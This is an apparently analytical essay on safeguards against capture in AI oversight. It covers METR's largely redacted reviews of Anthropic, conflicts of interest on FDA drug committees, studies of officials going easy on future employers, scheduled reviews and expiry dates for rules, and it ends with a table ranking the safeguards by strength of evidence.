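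Redaction can still leave the public with little to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Anthropic said its aim was to keep confidential information from other developers, which is a legitimate concern, especially since faster development elsewhere could also be dangerous.

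The same assessment exposed a problem with the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it made the speedup seem much further from the threshold than the private text did.

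In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Is a voluntary reviewer independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

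METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company, though we can't know what a more distant reviewer would have written. The concern about METR's authority is harder to answer, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission to return. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those banks can't remove the examiners.

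Voluntary review also tends to reach the companies that need it least. A developer with something to hide can decline, so we can't infer from Anthropic's openness how other developers would behave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did take part in a pilot run by METR, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They could not block publication, but METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to hold them firmly to account.

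These reviews can improve what a company says. METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public text. The final pollution survey in Gujarat showed that better audits led to cleaner factories, but there is no equivalent study of AI developers yet. Such a study would have to compare developers' safety practices before and after outside review, and preferably include developers that had no review as a comparison group.

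A simple improvement would be to have reviewers judge every redaction. METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. A law could require this kind of statement without forcing anyone to publish a secret.

### Conflicts of interest on drug committees

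Governments could also exclude experts who have money at stake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. The votes are advisory, but they are on record, so researchers can compare them with the experts' disclosed interests.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, first published in a medical journal in 2006 by Peter Lurie and colleagues at the campaign group Public Citizen, examined committee votes on drugs at meetings from 2001 to 2004. A meeting was 10 percent more likely to favor the drug for each member with any financial conflict of interest, according to the summary in Managed Healthcare Executive (2006). The researchers said nobody would tolerate such a bias in a jury. When they recounted the votes without the conflicted members, support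 for the drug usually fell, but the majority never switched sides.

Excluding committee members with conflicts of interest can narrow a vote without changing its outcome. Suppose a committee backs a drug by eight votes to four, and three of the eight supporters have ties to drug companies. Without those three, the committee would still back the drug, but by five votes to four.

This is some evidence that excluding conflicted members would change few decisions, but a recount without their votes can't measure how they influenced the discussion before the vote. If a conflicted expert persuaded two colleagues, the recount would still include those colleagues' votes. The sample was also small, and some members may not have disclosed all their interests.

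A larger study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug tended to vote for it, but those who also had ties to other companies did not, as reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

A strict ban on every industry tie would therefore exclude many experts who showed no measurable bias. This matters in AI because most people who understand frontier models have worked with a developer. It would make sense for a committee judging a particular model to exclude people who own shares in, or are paid to consult for, only that model's developer, and to be more lenient with people who advise several developers.

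But this leniency should not extend to committees that write rules. A drug company's competitors may benefit if its drug fails, so an expert with ties to several companies can have conflicting incentives. AI developers mostly share an interest in cheaper testing, so an expert paid by four of them could easily be biased towards a weaker rule. The safer choice for these committees is the EU's requirement that the chairs of its code have no financial interest in the outcome.

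### Do officials go easy on future employers?

An official may also have a conflict of interest because of a job they hope to get. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, many of whom leave to work for firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that could plausibly have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the examiners approved weaker applications.

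The leniency towards potential employers that never hired the examiner is especially telling because it is harder to explain as admiration for a firm's work. Admiration might account for leniency towards eventual employers, since examiners may simply have joined firms whose work they already admired.

By contrast, Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, for example by recovering more money and naming the chief executive as a defendant more often. Their study followed 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting fraud cases from 1990 to 2007. One explanation for the finding is that law firms want to hire people who have shown that they can win. However, lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

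The two studies are compatible if leniency depends on what impresses a future employer. A lawyer gains a reputation by winning difficult cases in public. A patent examiner makes thousands of private judgments, and a firm is more likely to look favorably on an examiner for approving its applications than for rejecting them. An official who investigates an AI developer after an accident is more like the lawyer, while one who decides whether a model's test results are alarming is more like the examiner, because outsiders often can't see the evidence.

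Neither study tested a cooling-off period, which makes officials wait before they join a company they oversaw. A one-year wait might reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it could also discourage good engineers from joining a government testing center, which would then depend more on developers' advice. It may be better to pay officials during the wait and, as an inexpensive check, have a second official review an examiner's decisions about any developer the examiner later joins.

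### Reviews and expiry dates

Even a well-audited rule can become outdated. Lawmakers can order officials to review a rule on a schedule, or make it expire unless somebody renews it. Both are meant to guard against capture, but if nobody acts, a rule due for review stays in force, while an expiring rule lapses.

Scheduled reviews can tighten a rule, as they did for US limits on common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review these limits every five years with advice from independent scientists. The agency cut the yearly limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter of air in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, although it later asked a court to throw out the 2024 cut. Other reviews left limits unchanged, and the EPA often missed its deadlines until someone sued.

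The law probably explains much of this. The EPA must set these limits to protect health and may not consider the cost of meeting them, so an industry can't win a looser limit by showing that the current one is expensive. Reviewers who considered the cost of AI testing rules could more easily loosen them.

Many required reviews lead to no changes. When GAO looked at nine federal agencies in 2007, it found that their voluntary reviews led to further action more often than reviews required by law. This may be because agencies choose to review rules they already suspect need changing. An official with a deadline and no particular concern about a rule can meet the requirement with a short memo.

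An expiry date forces legislators to pay attention to a rule, but it also helps the rule's opponents, who only have to prevent a vote. The US program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

Renewals can also reopen existing safeguards. The FDA's power to charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and Congress usually attaches other changes to the law that renews it. In 2007 it tightened the limits on drug committee members with conflicts of interest, and in 2012 it relaxed them. The relaxation may have been sensible, given how few votes the conflicts had changed, but it shows that a renewal can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. We therefore shouldn't count expiry as protection against dilution.

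For a minimum AI safety rule, a scheduled review is better than an expiry date if outsiders can sue when officials skip the review. An expiry date would suit an exemption or a relaxed pilot rule, because the stricter rule would return if nobody acted. ARI's federal plan would lapse after nine years, which is the wrong approach unless something at least as strict replaces it.

### Ranking the safeguards

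The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of the evidence about them, not by how much they achieve. For example, researchers have studied conflicted committee members quite thoroughly and found that removing them makes little difference to the result.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays, with rechecks | A randomized experiment on 473 plants, supported by studies of credit ratings | Much less false reporting and somewhat less pollution |
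| 2 | Excluding experts with conflicts | Thousands of recorded votes on drugs | Smaller majorities, but the same decisions |
| 3 | Limits on moving to industry | Large studies of officials' decisions, but none that tests a limit | Unclear, because some officials are lenient and others strict |
| 4 | Scheduled review or expiry | Histories of particular laws | Tighter or looser, depending on the legal test and the default |
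| 5 | Voluntary outside review | A few reviews, mostly of one AI developer | More candid public information; no measured effect on safety |

Voluntary review is last because it is new and nobody has compared reviewed developers with others, not because METR did it badly. It is the only one of the five that researchers have observed at a frontier developer. The delegated certification of the 737 MAX is another reason to take the first row seriously for AI. When the first auditors' contracts end, the six companies in the accord could move towards the Gujarat design by letting a body outside the industry choose the next auditors.
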